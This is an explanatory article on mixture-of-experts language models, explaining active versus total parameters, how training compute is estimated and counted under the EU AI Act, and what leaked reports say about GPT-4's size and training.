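# Mixture-of-Experts Models and the Measurement of Pretraining Scale: Active Parameters, Total Parameters and Training Compute

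## What is a mixture-of-experts model, and why does it have two parameter counts?

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model is a neural network that contains many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a small component, called the router, that sends each piece of text to only a few of them. The model therefore has two parameter counts, the total number it contains and the much smaller number it uses on each piece of text, called active parameters. Most of the large language models that developers released openly in 2026 have this design. Having two counts complicates the debate over whether developers stopped scaling up pretraining, the first stage of training, after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. Total parameters may show growth where active parameters show little, and neither count alone is enough to determine how much computation went into training a model.

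A language model operates on tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and represents each one as a vector, a long list of numbers. Its parameters are the numbers it has learned, and the model uses them to transform those vectors, layer by layer, into a prediction of the next token. In pretraining, the model learns to make that prediction across a very large body of text. In post-training, developers turn the raw predictor into a useful product, for instance by refining it for particular tasks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes a growing share of recent progress to techniques that developers apply after pretraining, but adds that more computing power in pretraining continues to help.

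Nearly all of these models are transformers, which are stacks of similar layers. Each layer has an attention part, which adds information from other tokens to each token's vector, and a feed-forward block, which processes each vector on its own. The feed-forward blocks hold a large share of the parameters. A dense model has one such block per layer, and every token goes through all of it.

### Inside an MoE layer

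An MoE layer keeps the attention part and swaps the single feed-forward block for several, each with its own parameters. A well-documented example is Mixtral 8x7B, an open model from the French company Mistral AI, which Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2024), in *Mixtral of Experts*, describe in enough detail to rebuild its parameter count by hand. Each of its 32 layers has eight experts. When a token's vector x reaches the experts, four things happen:

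1. The router, a small learned matrix, multiplies x and produces one score for each expert.
2. The layer keeps the k highest scores and discards the others. In Mixtral, k is 2.
3. A function called the softmax turns the remaining scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Scores of 2.0 and 1.0, for example, become weights of 0.73 and 0.27.
4. The chosen experts process x, and the layer adds their outputs together in proportion to the weights.

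In symbols, with Eᵢ for the experts and gᵢ for their weights, the output is

y = Σ gᵢ(x) · Eᵢ(x), summed over the k chosen experts.

The other six experts have a weight of zero, so the computer can skip them. That is the whole saving.

Each layer's router chooses a pair of experts for each token. With 28 possible pairs per layer, a token has about 2 × 10⁴⁶ possible routes through Mixtral, so the model does not simply send each token to one of eight separate models. The word "expert" is also misleading, because nobody assigns subjects to the experts, which learn together with the router. Jiang and colleagues found that physics-style papers in LaTeX, biology abstracts and philosophy papers were routed to experts in very similar patterns. The regularities they did find were closer to syntax. For instance, the indentation in code went to the same experts each time.

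Without correction, training tends to leave most experts idle. *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues, 2017) reports that its router settled on the same few experts for every input. The imbalance grows because the favoured experts get more training, so the router sends them still more tokens. Idle experts waste memory, and because large models spread their experts over many chips, one overloaded expert can delay the others.

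The usual remedy is to add a penalty for imbalance to the training objective. Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer (2021, *Switch Transformers*) used α · N · Σ fᵢPᵢ, where N is the number of experts, fᵢ is the fraction of tokens that expert i receives, Pᵢ is the average probability the router gives it, and α is a small constant. The penalty equals α when the load is perfectly even and αN when the router sends every token to one expert with certainty. They set α to 0.01, which balanced the load quickly without interfering much with the main prediction objective. They also capped the number of tokens an expert could take from each batch. Tokens over the cap, typically fewer than 1%, skipped the experts in that layer. Some newer systems adjust a bias on each expert's score as its load changes. An even load keeps the hardware busy, but it is not evidence that the experts have learned usefully different things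 (Li, 2026, *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models*).

Recent models tend to have many small experts rather than a few large ones like Mixtral's, which lets the router combine more pieces for the same amount of arithmetic. Researchers describe the size of the experts by their granularity. In *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026), an expert of granularity ½ has half the inner width of the corresponding dense block. Many models also have a shared expert that runs on every token, which is meant to save the other experts from each learning the same common patterns. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has both small experts and a shared one. According to the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka, each of its MoE modules has 256 experts, and each token uses the shared expert plus eight that the router selects. Li notes that Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B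 has 128 small experts per layer but dropped the shared one.

### Counting Mixtral both ways

Total parameters are all the learned numbers in a model, and a computer must hold them in memory to run it. Active parameters are those used in processing one token. Adding experts raises the total and leaves the active count almost unchanged; sending each token to more experts raises the active count and leaves the total alone. (Jiang and colleagues call the total the "sparse" parameter count, which is confusing, since it is the larger of the two.)

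Mixtral's published dimensions are enough to work out both parameter counts. Each expert consists of three 4,096 by 14,336 matrices, or about 176 million parameters. Over 32 layers, that comes to 5.64 billion for each of the eight expert positions. Attention takes 42 million parameters per layer, and the tables that convert tokens to vectors and back take 262 million in all. The routers have only about a million parameters across the whole model.

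| Part of Mixtral 8x7B | Held in memory | Active for one token |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 8 × 5.64 = 45.1 billion | 2 × 5.64 = 11.3 billion |
| Attention | 1.34 billion | 1.34 billion |
| Token tables | 0.26 billion | 0.26 billion |
| Sum | 46.7 billion | 12.9 billion |

The sums agree with the figures in Mistral AI's *Mixtral of experts* (2023), the announcement of the model.

Mixtral 8x7B has about 46.7 billion parameters in total and uses 12.9 billion of them for each token. Apart from the experts, it has the same architecture as an earlier dense model, Mistral 7B. By the same arithmetic, the dense model has 7.24 billion parameters, with 5.64 billion in its feed-forward blocks and 1.6 billion elsewhere. Reading "8x7B" as 56 billion parameters counts that 1.6 billion eight times, but Mixtral has it only once. The active count is higher than the 7 billion in the name because each token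 uses two experts, which adds another 5.64 billion to the dense model's 7.24 billion.

Dividing total by active parameters gives the sparsity factor. Mixtral runs two experts in eight, but its sparsity factor is 3.6 rather than 4 because attention and the token tables are always active. The effect is proportionally much larger in DeepSeek-V3, where the router picks only 3% of the experts but 5.5% of the parameters are active (37 billion of 671 billion), giving a sparsity factor of 18. Li approximates the active count as the parameters that always run plus the routed experts' parameters multiplied by k/N, the fraction of routed experts selected.

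Which parameter count matters depends on the purpose. Mistral AI's announcement claimed that Mixtral runs at the same speed and cost as a 12.9-billion-parameter model. A month later, Jiang and colleagues gave a more careful account, writing that the amount of computation depends on the active count but the memory needed depends on the total, and that routing adds some overhead.

### From an old idea to the standard design

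In 1991, as Li recounts, Jacobs and colleagues combined several small networks, or experts, through a gating network that weighted their outputs. Every expert ran on every input, so doubling the number of experts roughly doubled the computation. Shazeer and colleagues wanted networks that could absorb more knowledge with little extra computation. In 2017 they built models of up to 137 billion parameters, with thousands of experts of which only a handful ran at a time. These were recurrent networks, the main type for language before the transformer. Google's GShard then brought sparse experts to transformers at a scale of 600 billion parameters, with two experts per token, and in 2021 the Switch Transformer of Fedus and colleagues reduced this to one. Its largest version had 1.6 trillion parameters, over 140 times as many as T5-XXL, a dense model with 11 billion, but needed only about a seventh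 of the arithmetic to process a sequence of text.

The design has since become the norm among open models. By late November, Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* had catalogued 93 architectures with 2026 dates, 71 of them mixtures of experts. The collection is curated and includes several models that reuse another's architecture, so the exact share means little. The sizes are better evidence, since the largest dense model among the 93 has 33 billion parameters and the largest sparse ones have trillions. Closed models are harder to survey because their developers publish so little, though GPT-4 was reportedly a mixture of experts too. In December 2025, NVIDIA's *Mixture of Experts Powers the Most Intelligent Frontier AI Models* claimed that nearly all leading models since early that year had the design, but it gives no list and is also an advertisement for hardware to run such models.

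Models have also become sparser since Mixtral, although their sparsity varies widely. Raschka collected the parameter counts below, except Mixtral's, in *Percent Active Parameters per Token*.

| Model | Date | Total parameters | Active parameters | Sparsity factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | December 2023 | 46.7 billion | 12.9 billion | 3.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 18 |
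| DeepSeek V4-Pro | April 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 |
| JetBrains Mellum2 Thinking | June 2026 | 12 billion | 2.5 billion | 4.8 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | June 2026 | 550 billion | 55 billion | 10 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 27 |

How much a model has grown from one version to the next depends on which parameters are counted. Between DeepSeek's V3 and V4-Pro, total parameters rose by a factor of 2.4 and active parameters by a factor of 1.3.

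The active parameter count has also become ambiguous for some models. Inkling 2 Mini, released in November 2026, runs its middle 12 layers three times. Each token uses 3.4 billion distinct parameters, but the repeated layers raise the computation to that of 5.4 billion parameters used once each. DeepSeek V4.1-Flash uses 8 billion parameters per token when it reads a prompt and 16 billion when it writes an answer. It also has 196 billion parameters of add-on memory, which Raschka leaves out of the model's total of 552 billion. Some developers leave the token tables out of the active count, while others include at least part of them. These choices change the figures by a few per cent for most models, but comparing two unusual designs requires checking what each developer counted.

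### Measures of scale

When people say that a model is bigger than its predecessor, they may have any of six quantities in mind:

- Total parameters track the memory a model takes up and, more loosely, how much it can retain from its training text.
- Active parameters track the arithmetic needed to process one token.
- Training tokens track how much text the model went through in training, counting repeated passages each time.
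- Training compute tracks all the arithmetic in the final training run, in floating-point operations (FLOPs), and rises with both active parameters and training tokens.
- Serving cost tracks what it takes to run the finished model for users, which depends on memory and on the number of simultaneous requests as well as on arithmetic.
- Money tracks what the developer spent, and a figure for the final run's chip time alone can be far below one that includes staff, experiments and failed runs.

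## How is the training compute of a sparse model counted?

A model's training compute is roughly six operations per active parameter per training token. When those two figures are unavailable, one can instead multiply the number of chips by their running time and effective speed. Developers seldom publish a total, so most figures for large models come from one of these two calculations. People disagree about which computation to include in the total.

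### Six operations per parameter per token

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) sets out the rule for dense transformers: processing one token through a model with N parameters (the forward pass) takes about 2N operations. Nearly all the arithmetic in a transformer consists of multiplying vectors by matrices of parameters. Each parameter accounts for two operations, because it is multiplied by one number from the token's vector and the product is added to a running sum.

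Learning from the token also requires a backward pass, which works out how a small change to each parameter would affect the error in the prediction. Each matrix now takes part in two multiplications, each as large as the one in the forward pass. One carries the error back to the previous layer, and the other finds the correction for the matrix's own parameters. The backward pass therefore costs about 4N, and training on D tokens costs

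C ≈ (2N + 4N) × D = 6ND.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, checked the 6ND estimate against a full count of the operations in six dense models. The full counts were 0.99 to 1.10 times 6ND. Even in a dense model, N depends on which parameters are counted. Kaplan and colleagues left out the token tables, while Hoffmann and colleagues included them. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) examines this difference, which matters mostly for small models because the tables are a large share of their parameters.

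In an MoE model, N is the active parameter count. The backward pass skips the unused experts, as the forward pass does, because they did not contribute to the prediction. Two widely used guides apply the rule this way. *Estimation* documents the research group Epoch AI's database of AI models, and *Training Compute Thresholds* is a 2025 study for the European Commission by Erben, Negele and colleagues.

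Suppose a hypothetical model has 1 trillion total parameters, uses 100 billion of them for each token, and is trained on 20 trillion tokens. Its training compute is 6 × 10¹¹ × 2 × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. Using the total parameter count instead would give 1.2 × 10²⁶, which is too high by the sparsity factor of 10.

The rule leaves out three kinds of work:

- **Attention over long contexts.** Comparing a token with earlier ones takes arithmetic that grows with the length of the text and involves no parameters. Kaplan and colleagues put it at 2 × layers × context length × width per token in the forward pass. For Mixtral 8x7B, with 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, that adds 8% to the arithmetic at a context of 8,192 tokens and 133% at 131,072. Developers do most pretraining on shorter texts, so the error is usually small. Only about 5% of the training of Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model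 from Meta, used texts of 131,000 tokens, and Erben and colleagues found that 6ND gave 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations against 4.06 × 10²⁵ in a detailed count.
- **Routing.** Scoring the experts is trivial, because the routers are so small. Sending tokens to whichever chips hold their experts is a bigger burden, but it takes time and hardly any arithmetic. It slows the run down without changing 6ND.
- **Recomputation.** Keeping every intermediate result of the forward pass uses a lot of memory, so developers often discard some and calculate them again during the backward pass. Repeating the whole forward pass adds 2N per token, a third more work for the chips, and the model learns nothing extra from it.

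### Counting from the chips

The second method ignores the model's design:

C = number of chips × seconds × peak FLOP/s × utilisation.

Peak FLOP/s is the most operations per second a chip can perform, according to its manufacturer. Utilisation is the share of that peak used for useful arithmetic. It is well below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another. Erben and colleagues give a range of 20% to 60% for language models, and Epoch AI gives 30% to 50% for large runs.

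Suppose the developer of the invented model used 4,000 chips for 10 million seconds, or about 116 days. Each chip has a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, close to that of NVIDIA's H100 in 16-bit arithmetic, and utilisation was 30%. The training compute is then

4,000 × 10⁷ × 10¹⁵ × 0.3 = 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations,

the same as before. The chips also show why the total parameter count cannot be right here, since 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations in that time would have required a utilisation of 300%.

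Across 23 models with enough published detail for both methods, Erben and colleagues report that the two estimates typically differ by a factor of 1.4. A much larger gap is a reason to look for a mistake or an omission. If the hardware figure is far above 6ND, the developer may have trained on more tokens than it reported, or on very long texts. If it is far below, someone may have used the total parameter count or the wrong peak speed.

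Combining the two methods can also supply a missing number, such as the training time. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100s. At 40% utilisation, 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations would take 67 days, which is plausible because large runs usually last two to four months.

The check is weaker when the utilisation figure comes from the developer. Developers usually calculate utilisation by multiplying the tokens processed per second by the operations each token needs, about 6N, and dividing by the chips' peak. Putting that figure back into the hardware formula returns 6ND whether or not the token count is right. An outsider who assumes 40% utilisation gets a separate estimate, but the true value could be half or 1.5 times as large.

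Epoch AI prefers to count operations from the model's design when it can, because that avoids guessing hardware utilisation. Erben and colleagues recommend that regulators mainly use the hardware method, partly because it reveals less about a developer's design, but they want developers to report results from both methods.

### 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic

Halving the number of bits used to represent each number typically doubles how many operations a chip can perform per second, but makes each operation less precise. If the hypothetical developer had used 8-bit arithmetic at the same utilisation, the same chips would have done 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations in 116 days. An outsider who assumed 16-bit arithmetic would have estimated half that number.

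Epoch AI and Erben and colleagues both count an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one, on the grounds that, for a given number of operations, precision makes only a marginal difference to what the model can do. This seems reasonable for the common formats, but it means that switching from 16-bit to 8-bit operations can double training compute on the same chips. Erben and colleagues make an exception for BitNet, a design with 1-bit parameters, where they suggest replacing the 6 in 6ND with about 0.16. They derived that number from energy use, so the result is no longer a count of operations.

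### What belongs in the total, and the EU's threshold

What counts as training compute has legal consequences in the European Union. Under the AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ operations. Its developer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, and assess and reduce the risks. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how to count this compute. They are not binding, but they set out how the Commission interprets the law.

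The threshold is set in operations rather than parameters. In explaining a lower threshold of 10²³ operations, which helps to identify general-purpose models, the Commission says that training compute combines the number of parameters and the amount of training data in one figure. A regulator then needs only one limit. The law therefore treats the invented model, with its trillion parameters, like a dense model with 100 billion parameters trained on the same text. Both take 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, which is just over the higher threshold.

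The Commission's guidelines offer the formula 6PD, where P is the total number of parameters, only for some dense models. Applying it to a sparse model would overstate the training compute. For other designs, developers can multiply the number of passes by the operations in each pass, which amounts to using active parameters. In a footnote, the Commission also misstates when attention can be safely ignored. It compares the context length with the number of parameters, and the context length is far smaller in any modern language model. Kaplan and colleagues compared the context length with the width of the model's vectors.

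Developers may use any method they judge accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. An estimate of 9.3 × 10²⁴ for the invented model would be within that margin but below the 10²⁵ threshold, so the rule cannot distinguish models just above the threshold from those just below it. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models it estimated to be at or above 10²⁵. Erben and colleagues recommended raising the threshold to 10²⁶, arguing that the existing one would cover older models that probably posed no systemic risk.

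The Commission counts 8-bit and 16-bit operations equally and leaves out recomputation. On several other questions its answers differ from those of Erben and colleagues:

| Computation | European Commission | Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning updates | Included | Included |
| Generating private synthetic data | Included, with rejected samples | Excluded if other models could reuse the data |
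| Generating public synthetic data | Excluded | Excluded |
| Training the larger model used for distillation | Excluded | Excluded |
| Experiments and discarded runs | Excluded | Excluded |
| Earlier training of models combined into one MoE model | Included for all of them | Largest one only |

How the item in the last row is treated can change the total by a factor of ten. If a developer builds an MoE model from ten existing models that each took 10²⁵ operations to train, the Commission's wording points to a total of 10²⁶. Erben and colleagues would count 10²⁵, though they concede that a developer could use their method to hide compute.

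Continued pretraining, which means training an existing model on more text, raises a similar problem. The Commission treats all of a developer's later work on a model as part of the same model, so the total keeps growing. If the invented developer added 3 × 10²⁴ operations a year later, the cumulative figure would be 1.5 × 10²⁵, but only a fifth of it would be new. The cumulative figure is the one to use for estimating how capable the model might be, but the new compute alone may be more useful for judging whether the developer is scaling up.

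The 6ND rule does not hold for reinforcement learning, a form of post-training in which the model writes many answers, a grading system scores them, and the developer updates the model to make the better ones more likely. Writing needs only forward passes, which take 2N per token, while learning takes the usual 6N. If the developer trains on one answer in ten, it uses 20N on writing and 6N on learning for each token it trains on. Applying 6ND to those tokens alone would miss more than three quarters of the compute. This compute is no longer negligible. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that DeepSeek used about 20% of the compute for its reasoning model R1 on post-training. A total that includes reinforcement learning can therefore grow while pretraining stays the same, and Epoch AI records fine-tuning separately from the main figure.

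A small model's training compute can greatly understate the computation behind its abilities if the model was trained on synthetic data or by distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one. Suppose a dense model with 1 trillion parameters writes 1 trillion tokens of training text for the invented model. Writing the text takes 2 × 10¹² × 10¹² = 2 × 10²⁴ operations, a sixth of the invented model's own training compute. Training the larger model on 20 trillion tokens would have taken 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, and neither the Commission nor Erben and colleagues would add any of that to the smaller model's total.

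Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains that the usual figure for training compute covers the final version of a system. It excludes experiments and discarded runs because they help only through what the researchers learn from them, so it is a poor guide to how much computation a company's research uses.

### How many tokens per parameter?

A fixed amount of training compute can buy a large model trained on little text or a smaller one trained on more. Kaplan and colleagues favoured large models. With ten times the compute, they would have made the model 5.5 times larger and used only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues, at DeepMind, overturned this advice in 2022 after training more than 400 dense models with up to 16 billion parameters. One of their three methods was to fit the pretraining loss L, the average error in predicting the next token,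 with the formula

L(N, D) = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ.

E is the error that would remain even for a perfect model, because text is never fully predictable. The second term is the penalty for having too few parameters, and the third is for having too little text. Minimising L while holding 6ND fixed gives the best division of compute between parameters and tokens. All three methods indicated that parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate, and the best ratio was roughly 20 tokens per parameter.

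They then tested the prediction against Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. With about the same compute, they trained Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a collection of exam questions in many subjects, compared with 60.0% for Gopher. At Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter, C = 120N², so 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations would train a dense model with 316 billion parameters on 6.3 trillion tokens.

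Developers no longer treat the ratio as a target. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the ratio gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget and does not account for the cost of serving the model afterwards. A developer expecting many users may prefer to overtrain a smaller model. One of the Commission's examples is a model with 600 million parameters trained on 36 trillion tokens, or 60,000 tokens per parameter. A new model can therefore have fewer parameters than its predecessor but take more compute to train.

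For a sparse model, the ratio of training tokens to parameters is not well defined. The invented model has 200 training tokens per active parameter and 20 per total parameter, so it looks heavily overtrained by the first count and ideal by the second. Neither reading has much support, because Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their formula to dense models, in which a single parameter count, N, determines both the training compute and how much the model's limited size adds to the loss. In an MoE model, the compute depends on the active parameters, while the added loss depends on the inactive ones as well. Finding the best ratio requires fitting the loss to active parameters, total parameters and tokens together, and the answer may change with the sparsity factor. Hoffmann and colleagues mention an earlier study of MoE models, by Clark and colleagues, that related the loss to model size and the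 number of experts. That study used the same number of training tokens throughout, so it could not show how many tokens a sparse model should be trained on.

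## What is known about the size and training of GPT-4?

OpenAI did not publish GPT-4's size, and most of the figures in circulation come from a single newsletter article from July 2023. According to that article, GPT-4 is a mixture of experts with about 1.8 trillion total parameters and 280 billion active ones, and OpenAI trained it on 13 trillion tokens with about 2.2 × 10²⁵ operations. The figures are consistent with each other, and people at NVIDIA have since repeated several of them, but it is hard to tell how many of the sources are independent. If the figures are right, GPT-4 has ten times as many total parameters as GPT-3 but less than twice as many active ones, and its training took about 70 times as much compute.

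### The reported design

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, published *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE* (Patel and Wong, 2023). Patel and Wong wrote that they had gathered their information from "many sources", but named none. Only subscribers could read most of the article, but a summary was on Twitter by the next day, and Thompson (2023) reproduces it on his web page about GPT-4.

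Patel and Wong described a model with 120 layers and 16 experts. Each expert has about 111 billion parameters, added up over all the layers, and the router picks two experts for each token. Another 55 billion parameters, in the attention parts, are active for every token. The two parameter counts, in billions, are therefore

- total: 16 × 111 + 55 = 1,831
- active: 2 × 111 + 55 = 277

This gives a sparsity factor of 6.6, compared with 3.6 for Mixtral 8x7B and 18 for DeepSeek-V3. Each expert in a layer has roughly 0.9 billion parameters, five times as many as one of Mixtral's.

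With 13 trillion training tokens, the 6ND rule gives

6 × 277 × 10⁹ × 13 × 10¹² = 2.2 × 10²⁵ operations,

and Patel and Wong reported 2.15 × 10²⁵. They did make one slip, putting the arithmetic for a single token at 560 trillion operations. Two operations per active parameter comes to 0.55 trillion, a thousand times less. The training total does not contain the error.

The 13 trillion tokens include repeats, since OpenAI reportedly went through its text twice and its code four times. The distinct material would then total between 3.25 trillion tokens (if it were all code) and 6.5 trillion (if it were all text). After this stage, OpenAI reportedly added a component for reading images and trained on about 2 trillion more tokens. If that training updated the whole model, it would have added about 15% to the compute, for a total of 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

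### Checking the figures against the chips

Patel and Wong also reported that training used about 25,000 NVIDIA A100 chips for 90 to 100 days at 32% to 36% utilisation. An A100 performs at most 3.12 × 10¹⁴ operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. At full speed, 25,000 of them could perform 6.1 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days and 6.7 × 10²⁵ in 100 days. Multiplying by the reported utilisation gives 2.2 × 10²⁵, the same as before.

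The figures may agree only because Patel and Wong calculated the utilisation from their other numbers. Dividing 2.2 × 10²⁵ by the chips' maximum output gives a utilisation of 36% for a 90-day run and 32% for a 100-day run, which is the range they published.

The comparison still shows that the chips could have trained the model. The implied utilisation is towards the low end of what is plausible for a large run, which Patel and Wong blamed on frequent failures that forced OpenAI to restart from saved copies of the model. A dense model with 1.8 trillion parameters would have needed 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations to train on the same text, more than twice what the chips could deliver at full speed. If the hardware, the total parameter count and the token count are all roughly right, GPT-4 must be sparse.

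The figure of 55 billion attention parameters fits less well with Patel and Wong's report that GPT-4 uses multi-query attention. In a standard transformer layer, the feed-forward block has twice as many parameters as the attention part, which matches the reported 111 billion to 55 billion. Multi-query attention, which saves memory during serving, has only about half as many attention parameters, so the usual ratio would be about four to one. OpenAI may have chosen experts of an unusual width, or somebody may have inferred the 55 billion from a standard layout. Halving the attention parameters would barely change the total but would lower the active count by a tenth.

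The run reportedly cost $63 million, assuming a rental price of $1 per chip-hour. That is enough to rent 25,000 chips for 105 days, slightly longer than the reported training time. Patel and Wong stressed that the figure excludes experiments, failed runs, data collection, human feedback and staff, so OpenAI spent much more on developing GPT-4. They also estimated that by mid-2023 a developer could repeat the run on 8,192 H100s in 55 days for $21.5 million. That would require a utilisation of about 56% in 16-bit arithmetic, which seems optimistic given the 32% to 36% they reported for the original run.

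### Where the figures came from

OpenAI's technical report describes GPT-4 as a transformer pretrained to predict the next token and then refined with human feedback. In a passage that Thompson quotes, OpenAI cites competition and safety as its reasons for withholding the model's size, hardware, training compute and data. Several of the researchers discussed their methods in general terms with Fortune (2023) at the launch, but would not give the size of the model or the number of chips. The AI news site The Decoder noted that OpenAI had disclosed the parameter counts of all its earlier models. Patel and Wong dismissed the safety reason and argued that OpenAI kept the design secret because competitors could copy it.

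OpenAI wrote in the technical report that it spent eight months on safety research and testing before launching GPT-4 in March 2023, which means it had a trained model by about August 2022. NVIDIA was not yet shipping the H100 in quantity, so GPT-4 was probably trained on A100s.

On 24 January 2023, seven weeks before GPT-4 launched, Patel (2023) promised in the SemiAnalysis article *The AI Brick Wall* to explain which techniques GPT-4 would use to get past the limits of dense models. Patel and Wong later wrote that this article had already revealed the general architecture. SemiAnalysis therefore seems to have had its own information before any parameter count for GPT-4 appeared in the press.

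The first widely reported parameter count for GPT-4 was one trillion, published by the news site Semafor on 24 March 2023. Semafor had interviewed eight people familiar with OpenAI's history for the article, but its reporter would not comment on the number's source or accuracy when The Decoder asked. Nobody else had confirmed it.

In June, George Hotz, the founder of the self-driving company Comma.ai, said that GPT-4 consisted of eight models with 220 billion parameters each, or 1.76 trillion in all. The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023) quotes a reply from Soumith Chintala, a co-founder of the machine-learning software PyTorch, who wrote that he "might have heard the same" and guessed that people were sharing such information but did not want to say it openly. His reply makes the rumour more credible, but it also suggests that several people could have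 been repeating one source.

Hotz's total is close to the 1.78 trillion parameters in Patel and Wong's 16 experts, and each of his eight parts, at 220 billion parameters, is about the size of two of their experts combined. The two versions may describe the same design, with one of them garbled. Taken literally, they differ a lot in active parameters. If each token used two of Hotz's eight parts, at least 440 billion parameters would be active, and training on 13 trillion tokens would take 3.4 × 10²⁵ operations. The agreement on total parameters is therefore weak evidence about the number of active parameters.

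The Twitter summary also introduced errors. Patel and Wong had mentioned a public collection of about 5 trillion tokens of web text to show that 13 trillion was a plausible amount. The summary described this collection as part of GPT-4's training data, and its poster added guesses about pirated books and a secret set of textbooks. The Decoder then listed the web collection as training data. The original article is a safer source on the data.

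### NVIDIA's figures

The best support for the leak came from NVIDIA, which makes the chips that OpenAI used. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in his March 2024 keynote that OpenAI's state-of-the-art model had approximately 1.8 trillion parameters. According to the transcript in *Think in Context*, he added that training such a model had "apparently" taken three to five months on 25,000 chips of the A100's generation, and he put the computation at 3 × 10²⁵ operations or more. NVIDIA's slides used the label GPT-MoE-1.8T. Windows Report's *The 1.8T (trillion) parameters GPT-MoE might be GPT-4* (2024) quotes a post in which Jim Fan, a research manager at NVIDIA and former OpenAI intern, called it "GPT-4-1.8T". OpenAI neither confirmed nor denied this.

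NVIDIA's *Demystifying AI Inference Deployments for Trillion Parameter Large Language Models* uses a "GPT 1.8T MoE" model with 16 experts as its worked example. It does not name GPT-4, but the number of experts matches Patel and Wong's account rather than Hotz's.

NVIDIA is in a good position to know how OpenAI used its chips, but the 1.8 trillion parameters, the 16 experts and the 25,000 chips had all been public for eight months when Huang spoke, and his "apparently" makes the training time sound second-hand. He did give a longer training time than the leak, and *The NVIDIA GTC 2024 Keynote Live Blog* (Smith and Bonshor, 2024) records his estimate that 8,000 H100s would need 90 days, where Patel and Wong had 55 days for a similar number. NVIDIA had evidently done some of its own calculations, though perhaps starting from the leaked model size.

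Huang's operation count is a poor check on the leak. He described it as the product of 1.8 trillion parameters and "several trillion" tokens, and did not adjust for inactive experts. At six operations per parameter per token, 1.8 trillion parameters and 3 trillion tokens give 3.2 × 10²⁵ operations, so he may have reached a figure near the leaked one by using too many parameters and too few tokens.

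Inflection, an American AI company, said that it trained its Inflection-2.5 model with 40% of GPT-4's compute. Epoch AI assumes that this model took at least as much compute as its predecessor, for which Inflection reported 10²⁵ operations. GPT-4 would then have taken at least 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations, a little above the leaked figure. But Inflection was also an outsider and may have based its comparison on the same published numbers.

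Researchers have since treated the leaked figures as a standard reference. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, based on the hardware and the training time. But it took both from second-hand reporting, so its estimate does not confirm the leak. In its guide to estimation, Epoch AI gives GPT-4 as an example of its least certain category, where the true value could be 31 times higher or lower. Other writers omit this caveat. For example, *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) gives GPT-4's training time as 90 to 100 days without qualification.

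Training compute is probably the most reliable of the reported figures, because it does not depend on the architecture. At a utilisation of 30% to 50%, 25,000 A100s would perform between 1.8 and 3.4 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 to 100 days. The total parameter count has some support from NVIDIA. The active parameter count and the number of training tokens rest almost entirely on Patel and Wong, and neither can be worked out from the compute figure alone.

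### Why OpenAI chose a sparse model with only 16 experts

According to Patel and Wong, OpenAI wanted to scale up 100-fold from GPT-3. They thought that large companies could easily afford to train a dense model at that scale but that serving it was the obstacle. A dense model has to read every parameter from memory for each token it generates, and they calculated that a server with eight H100s could not do this for a trillion parameters fast enough to keep up with a quick reader. They put the practical limit at about 300 billion feed-forward parameters, and the two experts that GPT-4 uses for each token together have 222 billion.

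They also argued that extra experts let a model store more information from each training token, which is useful when good text is scarce. As evidence of scarcity, they said OpenAI would have needed twice as many tokens to follow the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. But GPT-4 had 47 training tokens per active parameter and 7 per total parameter, so it fell short of the ratio only if total parameters are counted. The repeated passes through the text and code are better evidence that OpenAI was short of data.

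Patel and Wong acknowledged that researchers had reached a lower loss with 64 to 128 experts than with 16. They wrote that OpenAI still chose 16 because models with many experts had trouble generalising across tasks and were less likely to converge in training, which made it cautious with such an expensive run. Serving was another reason, because with more experts each one would have had fewer requests to process at a time. The worries about training look dated now that developers routinely use hundreds of experts, but in 2022 nobody had shown that this would work in a commercial model of GPT-4's size.

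### How much bigger was GPT-4 than GPT-3?

GPT-3, which OpenAI described openly in 2020, is a dense model with 175 billion parameters, trained on 300 billion tokens. The table compares these figures with those reported for GPT-4.

| Measure | GPT-3 | GPT-4 (reported) | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 175 billion | 1,831 billion | 10 times |
| Active parameters | 175 billion | 277 billion | 1.6 times |
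| Training tokens, with repeats | 0.3 trillion | 13 trillion | 43 times |
| Training compute | 3.2 × 10²³ | 2.2 × 10²⁵ | 69 times |

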